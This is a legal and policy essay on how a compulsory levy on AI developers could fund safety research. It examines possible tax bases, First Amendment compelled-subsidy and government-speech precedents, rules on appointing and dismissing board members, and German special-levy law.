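Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers often bill by the token. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) proposed a percentage surcharge on those bills, with cloud companies checking the token counts. They rated taxes on tokens and on computing operations as equally easy to audit but thought the token tax less likely to discourage innovation. They wanted to replace tax revenue lost to automation, so they would charge only final consumers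 and exempt sales between businesses. A safety levy with that exemption would miss much of the industry's revenue.

A percentage surcharge on token bills is in effect a tax on part of a developer's revenue. A fixed charge per token would be harder to maintain because, as Irwin and colleagues acknowledged, the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on how each model divides text. They welcomed the incentive for developers to use fewer tokens, which would save energy, but lower token use would also shrink the tax base. A charge on each token of output would also be the closest equivalent to Minnesota's tax on ink. Neither the surcharge nor the fixed charge would cover models that a developer uses only internally, though New York's law treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk.

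Chips are physical goods from a few manufacturers, so they are easier to count, and a levy on them has little to do with speech. But most buyers are not frontier developers, and the Export Clause would exempt chips sold abroad. A levy on sales might miss a developer that rents computing power from a foreign data centre or, like Google, designs its own chips. Manufacturers can also design around a technical definition. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia produced versions that fell just below the limits.

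Revenue is probably the best base for a levy that has to last. Companies already keep audited accounts, and a charge on revenue still works if developers change how they train models or bill for them. Deciding which revenue counts is difficult. Google can put a model into its search engine without charging users separately, and a developer that gives its model away may have no AI revenue at all. Counting all of a company's revenue would capture Google's use of AI in search, but Google would then pay on its whole advertising business, while a developer that sells only AI would have no other revenue to charge.

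## Funding research without compelling speech

A levy can charge the right companies on a lasting base and still violate the First Amendment because of what it pays for. The amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not expel children for refusing to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. In Abood v. Detroit Board of Education (1977), it extended some of that protection to compelled payments. Detroit's teachers had to pay a union even if they did not join it. The Court let the union spend objectors' money on collective bargaining but not on unrelated political causes.

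A compelled subsidy is a forced payment for speech the payer disagrees with. The payer can still say the opposite, but people have an interest in choosing which opinions their money supports. That interest cannot invalidate every such payment, because all taxpayers help fund government statements they dislike. Courts therefore ask who is speaking and whether the payment serves any purpose besides the speech.

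Keller v. State Bar of California (1990) illustrates the second question. California lawyers must belong to the state bar and pay its dues. A unanimous Court let the bar spend the dues on anything germane to regulating lawyers and improving legal services, such as disciplining its members or proposing ethical codes. The bar could not use them to endorse gun control or a nuclear weapons freeze, two examples given in the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Product "Check-off" Programs* (2006).

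### Peaches, mushrooms and beef

Most of the law on industry levies comes from lawsuits by farmers who objected to funding generic advertising, which promotes a product without naming a brand. Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott (1997) concerned California nectarines, plums and peaches, which the Agriculture Department regulated through "marketing orders" that took effect only if a large majority of growers approved. The law allowed such orders to limit the quantity and quality of fruit on the market and even to set a uniform price, and it exempted them from the antitrust laws. Levies on the fruit paid for inspections, research and advertising.

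Wileman Brothers, a large producer, stopped paying its levies in 1987 after the ripeness and size standards caused problems with some of its fruit. It then also challenged the advertising. A trial court ordered Wileman and other fruit companies to pay $3.1 million in overdue levies, but an appeals court held that the advertising charge violated the First Amendment.

The Supreme Court upheld the charge by five votes to four. Justice Stevens's opinion treated it as ordinary economic regulation because the companies could still advertise however they liked, did not have to say anything themselves, and were not paying for political or ideological messages. He did not think that advertisements for peaches could cause a "crisis of conscience" for a company that sold them. He also found the advertising germane to a scheme that already required the companies to act together. The appeals court had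 faulted the government for not proving that joint advertising sold more fruit than separate advertising would, but Stevens left that question to Congress.

Four years later, in United States v. United Foods (2001), the Court struck down the mushroom growers' levy by six votes to three. The law let a Mushroom Council charge up to one cent a pound for promotion, research and consumer information, and most of the money paid for generic advertising. United Foods, a Tennessee company, stopped paying in 1996. It wanted to tell customers that its mushrooms were better than other growers', but the council's advertisements promoted all mushrooms alike.

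Justice Kennedy's opinion distinguished the fruit case because the advertising there was part of a wider regulatory scheme. No marketing order governed how growers produced or sold mushrooms, so they had no joint enterprise other than the advertising itself. Kennedy reasoned that the speech had to be germane to some purpose other than itself, because otherwise the test would exclude nothing. The Court had never upheld a compelled subsidy in a programme whose "principal object is speech itself".

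Justice Breyer's dissent pointed out that the ruling oddly gives governments a reason to regulate more, because a government may make an industry pay for advertising if it regulates that industry heavily, but not if it regulates it lightly. He also feared that the ruling would stop a legislature from making tobacco companies pay for advertising about the harms of smoking. Justice Stevens, who voted with the majority in both cases, left open whether an interest such as health might justify a compelled subsidy, a possibility that matters more for safety research than it did for mushroom advertising.

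The mushroom levy survived in a reduced form. The appeals court had held the law invalid only "to the extent" that it made growers pay for generic advertising, according to the Justice Department's petition in *United States v. United Foods, Inc.*, and the Supreme Court affirmed that judgment. The Mushroom Council then cut the levy and moved money to non-promotional work such as research into mushrooms' health and nutritional properties, the Congressional Research Service reported. No court ruled on whether that research spending was valid, but the council evidently considered it the safest use of the money. The council has since resumed promoting mushrooms as well.

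A case about beef made promotion legally safe again. Cattle sellers pay a levy of $1 a head, almost identical in design to the mushroom levy. In fiscal 2000 the national Beef Board collected over $48 million and spent over $29 million of it on domestic promotion, including the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." The board also paid for food-science research. Some ranchers complained that advertising beef in general undercut their efforts to sell American, grain-fed or Angus beef as superior.

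In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the levy by six votes to three. The government won by arguing that the advertisements were its own speech, an argument it had raised too late in the mushroom case. Justice Scalia wrote that citizens have no First Amendment right to avoid funding government speech, whether through general taxes or a levy on one industry.

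The advertisements counted as government speech because the government "effectively controlled" them. Congress had prescribed the basic message. An industry committee designed the campaigns, but the agriculture secretary appointed half its members and could remove any of them. Department officials attended the meetings and had rejected or rewritten some proposals, and the secretary had the final say over every word.

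Justice Souter objected in dissent that many of the advertisements named "America's Beef Producers" as their funder and did not mention the government, so voters could hardly hold officials responsible for them. This objection is serious because the rule rests partly on political accountability. Justice Scalia answered that a payer's rights do not depend on whether the audience recognises the government as the speaker. The analysis would change if the audience thought the message was the payer's own, and the U.S. Supreme Court left that claim open for someone with better evidence. Justice Thomas gave the hypothetical example of West Virginia making the family from the flag-salute case run an advertisement reciting the Pledge as "A Message from the Barnette Children".

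### How much control makes speech the government's

Lower courts have accepted less control than the secretary had over the beef advertisements. A state beef council usually keeps 50 cents of each dollar that ranchers pay. In 2016 the ranchers' group R-CALF sued over the money going to Montana's council, and a federal judge barred the council from spending it on promotion without the ranchers' consent. A divided appeals court affirmed the order in 2018.

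Meanwhile, the Agriculture Department had signed agreements with the state councils that required its advance approval of "any and all promotion, advertising, research, and consumer information plans". Texas's council alone made more than 650 submissions. The magistrate judge who had first sided with the ranchers then changed his recommendation, according to the district court's order on Justia, and the department won.

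The appeal concerned a gap in the agreements, under which state councils could also transfer money to outside groups, whose material did not need advance approval. The Ninth Circuit's *Ranchers Cattlemen Action Legal Fund United Stockgrowers of America v. Vilsack* (2021) held that this material was government speech too, because federal rules fixed its general message, officials could attend the meetings where the transfers were discussed, and the department could cut off a council whose spending it disliked. The department's power to control the speech was enough, even if it did not use that power. FarmSTAND's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari Appendix* (2022) accompanied R-CALF's request for Supreme Court review, which the Court denied.

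R-CALF also wanted an order keeping the agreements in force, because the department had signed the first one only after the magistrate judge recommended ruling against the department. The Ninth Circuit refused, reasoning that the agreements had lasted five years and that neither side could end one alone. A drafter can avoid this dispute by putting the approval power in the statute.

California's table-grape levy involved even less supervision. Growers fund a commission of 18 growers and one member of the public. The state agriculture secretary appoints each grower from the top two candidates in a district election. Neither the secretary nor the department's staff had helped write or approve the commission's advertisements. *Is a Grape Just a Grape?* recounts how the commission lost an early round in federal court, then added a government-speech defence and won.

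Growers brought similar claims under the state constitution and lost again. The California Supreme Court's *Delano Farms Co. v. Cal. Table Grape Commission* (2018) held that the advertisements were government speech because the legislature had chosen the basic message and the commission was answerable to the state. For example, the state could audit the commission's accounts, and anyone the commission had wronged could appeal to the secretary. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Delano Farms Company v. California Table Grape Commission* had objected that growers can vote to disband the commission, which nobody can do to a real government. That vote makes the commission look more like a trade association, but the court did not treat the growers' role as decisive.

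A statute cannot make a fund governmental for First Amendment purposes just by calling it governmental. California's highest court had classified the state bar as a government agency before Keller, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to follow that label on a federal question. The bar mostly gave advice, and lawyers rather than the public paid for most of it. A 1995 case about Amtrak, the national passenger railway, gives drafters firmer guidance. It held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by special law to pursue public objectives and permanently keeps the power to appoint most of its directors.

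These rulings fit research less well than they fit advertising. A legislature can decide in advance that advertisements will praise grapes, and it can choose which questions researchers study, but it cannot decide what an experiment will find. To control what researchers report, officials would have to review reports after the results were in, and readers would have less reason to trust a report that officials could rewrite.

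### Whether research is speech

None of the three farm cases decided whether research is speech, although all three levies could fund research. The grape commission spent about $1.9 million on research in 2010–11, or 22 percent of its programme spending, but the growers' constitutional claim concerned its promotional messages. A court would probably find that some parts of a research programme are speech and others are not.

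Running an experiment is mostly conduct rather than speech. A team that tests whether an AI model will help someone make a pathogen rents computers, pays staff and records the results. A levy for that work resembles a fee for fruit inspections. When the fruit companies argued that paying for joint advertising left them less money for their own, Justice Stevens replied that inspection fees have the same effect without raising a First Amendment problem.

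A payer could cite Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". But the challengers in that case wanted to use information, and they objected to a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of pharmacy records. A right not to pay for experiments would go well beyond that ruling. Some AI research also consists of writing code, which can be protected expression, but the payer would still have to identify a message in the code that it disagreed with.

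Publishing the results is speech, so it matters who is speaking. A paper that a federal agency writes and issues is government speech. A university team that publishes without official approval is probably speaking for itself, which gives a payer grounds to allege a compelled subsidy. The government could reply that the levy mainly pays for experiments and that a paper at the end of a two-year study is incidental. That would distinguish it from the mushroom levy, which mainly paid for advertising.

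The comparison with the fruit case is weaker, because marketing orders restricted how the companies did business, while a research levy on its own requires only payment. A drafter can strengthen the comparison by linking the research to rules that the companies paying the levy must follow. If regulators use the results to design the safety tests that new models must pass, publishing those results becomes part of a regulatory scheme.

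Policy recommendations are riskier because they are closer to politics. Keller allowed a state bar to spend mandatory dues on proposing ethical codes but not on endorsing a nuclear weapons freeze. A recommendation that regulators adopt a new test for dangerous capabilities resembles the ethical codes, while one about which weapons the military should buy resembles the freeze. Many recommendations fall between the two, and a private fund would have to defend each one separately.

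The statute behind the health insurers' levy avoids much of this problem by requiring PCORI to release findings without policy recommendations or advice on what insurers should cover. An AI research fund could follow the same rule and leave others to decide what the findings mean for policy. The rule would have a drawback, since the people who run a safety test are often well placed to say what should happen when a model fails it.

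Public campaigns face the greatest risk. If a private fund spent levy money on billboards warning people not to trust chatbots, a legal challenge would closely resemble the mushroom case. Breyer's example suggests that a health warning might deserve different treatment, but he was writing in dissent.

A government can run such a campaign. California spends part of its cigarette tax on anti-smoking advertisements, some of which attack the tobacco companies directly, including one that showed cigarettes raining down on a schoolyard. Tobacco companies argued that the state was making them pay for attacks on themselves. In 2004, a year before the beef ruling, the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument because the state was the speaker.

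### Funds that the government does not control

A fund that lets its researchers publish without official approval loses most of the government-speech defence. It can still argue that the speech is germane to a legitimate programme, but that defence comes from Abood and Keller, and Abood has since been overruled.

The Supreme Court overruled Abood by five votes to four in Janus v. AFSCME (2018). Mark Janus, who worked on child support cases for the state of Illinois, had to pay about $45 a month to a union he had not joined. Justice Alito reasoned that a union's bargaining with a government over pay and budgets is political speech. The union therefore could not take any money from non-members without their consent.

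Non-members' payments to the union had to meet at least "exacting scrutiny", which requires a compelling interest that the government could not achieve in a much less restrictive way. Preventing non-members from benefiting from bargaining for free was not enough. Supporters of farm levies often make the same argument about growers who would benefit from joint advertising without paying. The danger that the research is meant to reduce would be a stronger defence for a research levy.

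How far Janus reaches beyond public-sector unions is disputed. The Reason Foundation's *Amicus Brief* urged the Supreme Court to apply Janus to farm levies, noting that the grape ruling had relied on Abood 34 days before Janus overruled it. The Court did not take the grape case. In her Janus dissent, Justice Kagan observed that the majority had not questioned the decisions on bar dues, student fees or farm advertising. The government-speech rule does not depend on Abood, so Janus leaves it intact.

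Keller is more vulnerable to being overruled because it borrowed Abood's reasoning. In 2020 the Court declined to reconsider Keller, with Justices Thomas and Gorsuch dissenting. Lower courts still follow it, and some read "germane" narrowly. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit held that some of the Louisiana bar association's activities, including Twitter posts about the health benefits of walnuts, were not germane to its purpose.

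Janus therefore probably does not threaten a levy that pays for experiments and publishes the results. It would help a company that objected to a private fund's lobbying. The risk grows as the fund spends more on persuading the public or Congress, even if it calls that work research.

Board of Regents v. Southworth (2000) offers another defence. Students at the University of Wisconsin paid an activity fee of $331.50 a year, part of which supported student groups, and some objected to the groups' politics. The Supreme Court ruled for the university without dissent. Justice Kennedy thought that courts could not sensibly decide which ideas were germane to a university, because a university exists partly to expose students to many ideas. He instead protected the objectors by requiring viewpoint neutrality, which meant the university could not favour or disfavour a group because of its opinions.

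Kennedy questioned the part of the programme that let students vote to fund a particular group or cut off its money, because it seemed to replace neutrality with majority rule. The Court sent that question back to the lower courts. On remand, the Seventh Circuit added that the people who distribute such money need standards that limit their discretion.

A research fund could apply the rule by choosing subjects rather than conclusions. It might invite proposals on whether AI models behave differently when they detect a test, and pay for good studies whatever the results. It could not limit the money to applicants who believed that models do behave differently. The fund could still reject weak proposals. In National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley (1998), the Court accepted that an agency awarding grants by competition has to judge quality.

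Southworth would also limit any role for the payers. If developers could vote down individual grants, the fund would have much the same problem as the student referendum. A neutral fund could refuse to support any policy recommendations, provided it applied the rule equally to authors who thought the models were safe, but it could not single out people likely to recommend a halt to AI development.

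It is unclear whether this defence works outside a university. Kennedy based it on the educational value of open debate among students, and an AI developer might argue that, unlike a student, it never chose to join a university. Still, the rule fits research grants better than advertising, because a research fund, like a university, has reasons to support people who disagree.

A ruling on arts funding makes the neutrality defence more important. In September 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island held that the National Endowment for the Arts could not penalise an application because the project promoted "gender ideology". The judge treated the projects as the artists' speech, not the government's. If courts treat research grants the same way, researchers will gain some protection from political interference, but the government will find it harder to tell levy payers that the resulting papers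 are its own speech.

### A report that calls for a halt

Suppose a developer owes $40 million of a $200 million levy, and the fund spends $500,000 on a report concluding that companies should stop selling their most capable models until better safety tests exist. The developer has paid $100,000 of the report's cost, and so has helped fund an argument against its own main product.

If officials at a federal agency wrote the report and the head of the agency approved it, the developer should lose. Under the beef ruling, the agency may take a position that harms the payers, and it may fund the report with a levy on only a few companies. The developer would have a better claim if the report appeared to express the developer's own views, for example because it was published under the name "America's AI Developers". The report could probably state that a levy on developers paid for it, since the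 U.S. Supreme Court found a similar line too general to link the beef advertisements to any particular rancher.

The result is less certain if a university team wrote the report under a grant to study how models fail safety tests, and added the call for a halt in its last chapter. The team would probably be speaking for itself. The government would argue that most of the money paid for experiments, that the recommendation concerned the same risks as the levy, and that the fund would have supported a study just as readily if it had found no need for a halt. The government would probably win if the fund's records supported that last point. Emails showing that reviewers chose the team because it already wanted a halt would badly damage the defence.

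The developer would have its strongest case against a levy-funded private foundation that answered to no public official and commissioned the report to influence a vote in Congress. A campaign to stop the sale of a product is political speech, and the foundation could not claim to be neutral about a conclusion it had ordered. Keller and Janus would both support the developer.

The remedy the developer could win depends partly on how the fund keeps its accounts. When the ranchers won at trial in the beef case, the judge barred all further collection, even from ranchers who were willing to pay. He ordered no refunds because he thought it would cost too much to work out what share of the levy had paid for the disputed speech. If an AI research fund recorded the cost of each report separately, a court could order a refund of $100,000, or 0.25 percent of the developer's bill, and leave the rest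 of the levy in place.

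## Deciding who controls the fund

A developer's suit over an unwelcome report is weakest if an agency head approved the report and strongest if a private foundation commissioned it. Control by officials also satisfies the private nondelegation doctrine. A research fund run by politicians is therefore the safest in court, but they can steer its research or stop it. AHRQ, which went more than a year without issuing a new grant, belongs to a department whose head the president can dismiss at any time. An independent fund protects the research better but is easier to challenge on both legal grounds.

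The two defences require control over different things. Private nondelegation concerns power over the payers and the money, while the government-speech defence concerns what researchers publish. A statute can therefore give officials the final decision on every grant without letting them edit the results. The fund then still has a good answer to a private nondelegation claim, but it has to defend the resulting papers in some other way, for example by showing that it chose projects without regard to viewpoint.

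### Who may appoint the board

The Constitution's Appointments Clause governs "Officers of the United States", meaning people who hold a continuing federal position and exercise significant authority. The president appoints principal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may allow a court, the head of a department or the president alone to appoint inferior officers, who generally work under someone the Senate has confirmed.

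Congress may not appoint officers. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court rejected how the Federal Election Commission was chosen, because congressional leaders picked four of its six voting members. A commission chosen this way could gather and publish information, which helps Congress legislate, but it could not make rules, sue people or decide who was eligible for public money. A board that only carries out studies could argue that its members are not officers, but that argument is harder to make for a board that awards grants, as PCORI's does. The head of GAO, who works for Congress, appoints most of PCORI's board. The statute describes PCORI as a non-profit corporation outside the government, and no court appears to have decided whether that makes the appointments valid.

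A drafter should worry more about how board members are appointed than about how they can be dismissed. In 2018 the Court ordered a new hearing for a man whose case had been decided by an improperly appointed judge. In 2021 it held that an unlawful limit on dismissing an official does not by itself void the official's actions, and that challengers must show the limit harmed them. A developer could therefore hope to overturn a bill from a board appointed by the wrong person, but would probably still have to pay if the board's members were merely too hard to dismiss.

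### The accounting board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is funded mostly by a levy on public companies and brokers. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. Congress set it up as a private non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Originally, the SEC could dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or neglect, after a hearing.

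In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), a small Nevada accounting firm sued after the board criticised its audits and began to investigate it. Both sides agreed that the board was part of the government, whatever the statute called it, and that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. A president who thought a board member was doing a bad job could therefore dismiss neither the member nor the commissioners for keeping that member. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that these two layers of protection together left the president with too little control.

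Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the SEC already controlled nearly everything the board did, including its spending. Chief Justice Roberts replied that changing an agency's whole budget is a poor way to control one official. Approving a research board's budget may therefore not provide enough control if nobody can dismiss its members.

The Court removed the limit on dismissing board members but left the rest of the law in place, including the levy that funds the board. It also upheld the SEC's power to appoint the members (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, 2010). In 2021, after a change of president, the SEC dismissed the board's chairman and announced that it would seek candidates for all five seats. The SEC still has to approve the $350 million budget that the board adopted for 2027, according to *PCAOB approves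 five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

For decades Congress protected commissioners by letting the president dismiss them only for cause. It relied on Humphrey's Executor (1935), in which the Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging misconduct, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to get her job back.

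The Supreme Court ruled against Rebecca Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it on his behalf. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and that the founders disagreed about it.

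Under the majority's test, an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". The FTC easily met that test because it made binding rules, decided cases and sued companies. A research commission that audited developers and fined them for not paying would meet it too. Awarding grants is less clearly an act "against" anyone. Roberts declined to define the outer limits of executive power, and noted that Congress has also chartered the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University.

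A drafter could use this opening by leaving collection to the IRS and having the board only award grants. The argument is respectable but risky, because the Court in Buckley treated decisions about eligibility for public money as work for officers. Talking Points Memo reported that Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion on the same day, described the new rule as "categorical".

The most similar dispute involves the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress created for research and training on conflict. Trump dismissed most of its board in March 2025. A trial judge held that the institute did not exercise executive power, but an appeals panel suspended her ruling, reasoning that the institute's work abroad was part of foreign policy. A fund for domestic AI research would have a better argument, though both rulings came before Slaughter.

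The Court accepted job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of a historical tradition going back to the country's first national banks. On the day of the Slaughter decision, it ruled for Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, because the administration had not let her argue her case before dismissing her, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). The closest equivalent to the Fed in research is probably the Smithsonian Institution, founded in 1846, whose regents include the chief justice and members of Congress. But the Smithsonian does not depend on compulsory payments from an industry.

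Fixed terms are still lawful, but they no longer guarantee that members can finish them. Roberts cited James Madison's proposal that the Treasury's comptroller serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". Under the old rule, a new president would normally have waited until the third year to choose a majority of a five-member research commission with staggered five-year terms, one ending each year. If the commission exercises executive power, the president can now dismiss all five members on the first day, although the Senate may be slow to confirm replacements.

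Congress can still require Senate consent, a minimum number of members present or a supermajority vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But these rules can make it easier to block a research fund's grants. If a five-member commission needs four votes to approve a grant, a president can halt all new grants by dismissing two members and not nominating replacements. Developers would keep paying the levy, but the money would go unspent. The statute should at least let staff keep paying existing grants when seats are empty.

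Congress may still be able to protect lower-ranking officials from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has twice let Congress limit the dismissal of certain inferior officers, and that Slaughter did not explicitly address them. If a cabinet secretary appointed the grant board and could dismiss members only for cause, the board would have one layer of protection, because the president can dismiss the secretary at will. In the PCAOB case, the Court struck down two layers. This is probably the best legal way to make the board secure, but it may not last. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, called some of the Slaughter opinion's language "exceptionally broad" and thought it could reach virtually all federal employees, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A drafter who tries this approach should add a clause that keeps the fund running if a court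 strikes down the protection.

### Four forms of governing body

| Form | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Who approves the budget | Likeliest legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme inside an agency | The president and Senate choose the agency head, who chooses the programme's director | The president can dismiss the agency head, who supervises the director | The agency head, within limits set by Congress | Suits by researchers over refused or cancelled grants |
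| Independent federal commission | The president, with Senate consent | The president, at will if the commission exercises executive power | Congress, or the commission itself if the statute allows | A suit over any limit on dismissal |
| Private non-profit under an agency | The agency | The agency | The agency | Private nondelegation, or lack of authority to create the body |
| Private foundation | Its own board | Its own board | Its own board | Private nondelegation and compelled subsidy |

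A programme run inside a government agency gives levy payers the fewest grounds for attack, but it also leaves researchers most exposed to political interference. In August 2025 President Trump ordered political appointees to review new federal grants and told them not to defer routinely to expert reviewers. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so Congress can protect a review process by writing it into the statute.

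An independent commission used to be the obvious compromise. *Slaughter* removed much of its advantage, though a commission still has several members who must argue in front of one another. The ruling also removed one legal risk. In 2025, Justice Kavanaugh worried about broad delegations to agencies outside the president's control and suggested, as one solution, letting the president dismiss their heads, according to *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review.

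The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), which helps run the telephone levy, is the model for a supervised non-profit. An association of carriers owns it, and the FCC's chair selects its directors from nominees put forward by carriers and groups that benefit from the fund. The Supreme Court upheld USAC's role in setting the levy, so industry ownership does not invalidate a levy if an agency is actually in charge.

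If a research statute copied the right to a fresh review by the FCC, every rejected applicant could ask officials to redo the scientific review. The statute could instead limit appeals to procedural errors and conflicts of interest. That would probably satisfy the Court if the agency also approved the final list of grants, but the Court counted the fresh review in USAC's favour and has not ruled on a narrower appeal.

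A supervised non-profit may also count as part of the government for First Amendment purposes, as Amtrak did. The fund's own publications then look more like government speech, but its directors may be officers of the United States, and the Constitution limits who can appoint them. The PCAOB ruling treated the SEC's commissioners together as the head of a department, so an appointment by a commission's chair alone may not be valid.

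A fully private foundation would be the hardest form to defend. If it could set the rate, it would resemble the coal boards that the Court struck down in 1936. If Congress fixed the rate and the foundation only spent the money, the outcome would be uncertain. The Court's main cases concern private bodies that set wages, prices or charges for others, and it has not ruled on a private foundation that receives a levy directly and spends it as it likes. Letting each developer choose among several approved foundations would weaken the compelled-subsidy claim, but developers could then avoid any foundation that published embarrassing results.

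### Giving researchers room under official control

The best precedent for expert independence under official control is Kennedy v. Braidwood Management (2025). The US Preventive Services Task Force consists of volunteer medical experts, and insurers must fully cover the services it rates highly. The statute requires task force members to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". An employer that objected to covering HIV-prevention drugs argued that the members were principal officers, whom the Senate had to confirm.

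The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that the task force's members were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block a recommendation before it took effect. "Independent" meant that they had to use their own judgement, but officials could still overrule them. A research board can work on the same terms, but they give it little independence. Within two weeks of the ruling, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. postponed the task force's next meeting.

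Peer review fits this pattern if the reviewers recommend grants and an official makes them. Federal law goes further at the National Institutes of Health, where officials can make most research grants only if outside scientists have recommended them. The reviewers can therefore block a grant but cannot require one. The Supreme Court has not decided whether giving private people a power to block grants violates the private nondelegation doctrine. A cautious legislature would let the agency head fund a rejected proposal after publishing an explanation. Peer review also helps show that the fund chose projects on quality rather than viewpoint, although it makes the resulting papers look less like the government's own speech.

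A published agenda lets officials settle the main questions before anyone knows which laboratory will apply or what it will find. The PCAOB began gathering public views on its priorities in March 2026 and approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 that November, Umesh reported. *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) reports that the board also revised its research and rule-making agendas after its first public comment period on them. If an agency must approve a research fund's agenda, that requirement is good evidence that officials control the fund's policy. A new administration can still change the agenda, but having to consult the public first would slow the change and expose the reasons for it.

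A duty to give reasons for a veto should also be lawful. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies. Restricting which reasons count is riskier. If an official could reject a grant only for fraud, the board would in practice have the final say, and a court might hold that its members were principal officers or, if they were private people, that they were exercising government power. The statute should let the official reject a grant for any reason connected with the programme's purpose, and require the official to publish that reason within, say, 30 days.

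Researchers may struggle to enforce this duty. In 1993 the Court held that judges normally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum among programmes, so the statute needs criteria that a judge can apply. In August 2025 it indicated that researchers seeking to restore cancelled federal grants probably have to sue in a special court for money claims, even if they challenge the policy behind the cancellations in another court. The statute should name one court that can hear challenges to both the cancellations and the policy.

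Rules that stop payers from choosing grants address the main objection in the 1936 coal case, which was that companies had power over rivals with opposing interests. In 2016 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning when it held that Congress could not let Amtrak help write rules for the freight railways it competed with for track. A developer on a grant board could likewise vote for studies of a rival's weaknesses and against studies of its own. No court has held that a conflict-of-interest rule can make up for a lack of official supervision, so an official still has to make the final decision.

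A complete ban on people from the industry would exclude many who know how frontier models fail. The statute could let developers' employees suggest research topics in public but not score proposals or vote on grants. It could also bar former employees from voting for two years after they leave, and for as long as they hold shares in a company that pays the levy.

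## Passing the tests of other legal systems

Most of the American rules come from the US Constitution, so a levy that satisfies them can still fail in another country. Germany, the European Union, Canada and Australia also charge industries for particular purposes, but they differ in how closely the payers must be connected to what the money buys, and Germany requires the closest connection.

### Germany's special levies

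When German law makes one group pay for one task, the charge is often a special levy (*Sonderabgabe*), which is neither a tax nor a fee. The Federal Constitutional Court has been wary of these charges since 1980, when it set out its main test. The German constitution, the Basic Law, divides tax revenue between the federal government and the states, and a special levy raises money outside that division. The payers also owe the same taxes as everyone else, so they pay for public business twice. Money in a separate fund can also be left out of parliament's yearly budget debate.

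Germany's Federal Constitutional Court says in *Duties collected for the Agricultural Marketing Fund incompatible with the Basic Law* (2009) that special levies must "remain a rare exception". The legislature must have an aim beyond raising money, and the payers must be a homogeneous group, already set apart from the public by a shared interest or situation. The legislature can't assemble a group just to charge it. The group must also be closer to the levy's purpose than other taxpayers are, and close enough to bear a special responsibility for paying. The money must be used to benefit the group.

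Parliament must also document the levy in its budget papers and check periodically whether the levy is still justified. In a paper on the 2009 ruling, the Bundestag's research service treated this periodic review as a separate condition.

A German surcharge on electricity bills failed the test in 1994. It funded subsidies for domestic coal, so that the country's power stations would not depend on imported fuel. The court held that electricity customers had little in common beyond using electricity, as nearly everyone does, and that a secure energy supply is a concern of the whole public. If the government wanted the subsidies, it had to pay for them from general taxes.

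### Farm advertising and German films

In 1969 Germany set up a fund to promote its farm products, financed by a compulsory levy on food and farming businesses. eFeedLink (2009) reported a budget of €90 million a year, of which €80 million went to a marketing company and €10 million to a bureau that published market prices. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the levy in 1990, except for forestry businesses. In February 2009 it declared the levy void from July 2002 at the latest.

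The court distinguished a levy that makes a group answer for the consequences of its own conduct from one that makes it pay for a benefit the state has chosen for it. The farm levy was of the second kind. It also restricted businesses' constitutional freedom to operate by taking money they could have spent on their own advertising. Such a levy must bring its payers an "evident benefit", and the court found too little evidence that state-organised advertising worked better than private advertising.

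State promotion can pass this stricter test if it offsets a serious disadvantage. In 1990 the court could still assume that German farmers faced such a disadvantage in competing with the rest of the European Community. By 2002 the industry was too secure for that argument, so the levy had lost its justification even though its terms had hardly changed. The Bundestag's researchers noted that the marketing company and the price bureau lost their funding immediately. The Federal Constitutional Court later struck down a similar levy on the timber and forestry industry.

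American mushroom growers defeated a levy very similar to the German one on free-speech grounds. The German court did not consider who was speaking, so the government-speech defence that saved the American beef levy would not have helped the German levy.

In January 2014 the court rejected cinema operators' challenge to a levy that supports German film-making. It treated cinemas, video distributors and broadcasters as one group because they all make money by showing films, and it accepted the legislature's view that a healthy German film industry benefits them. The outcome probably differed from that of the food levy mainly because no single cinema could keep a national film industry going, whereas a food company can buy its own advertisements. In May 2014 the court also left in force a levy for marketing German wine, so even advertising levies can survive.

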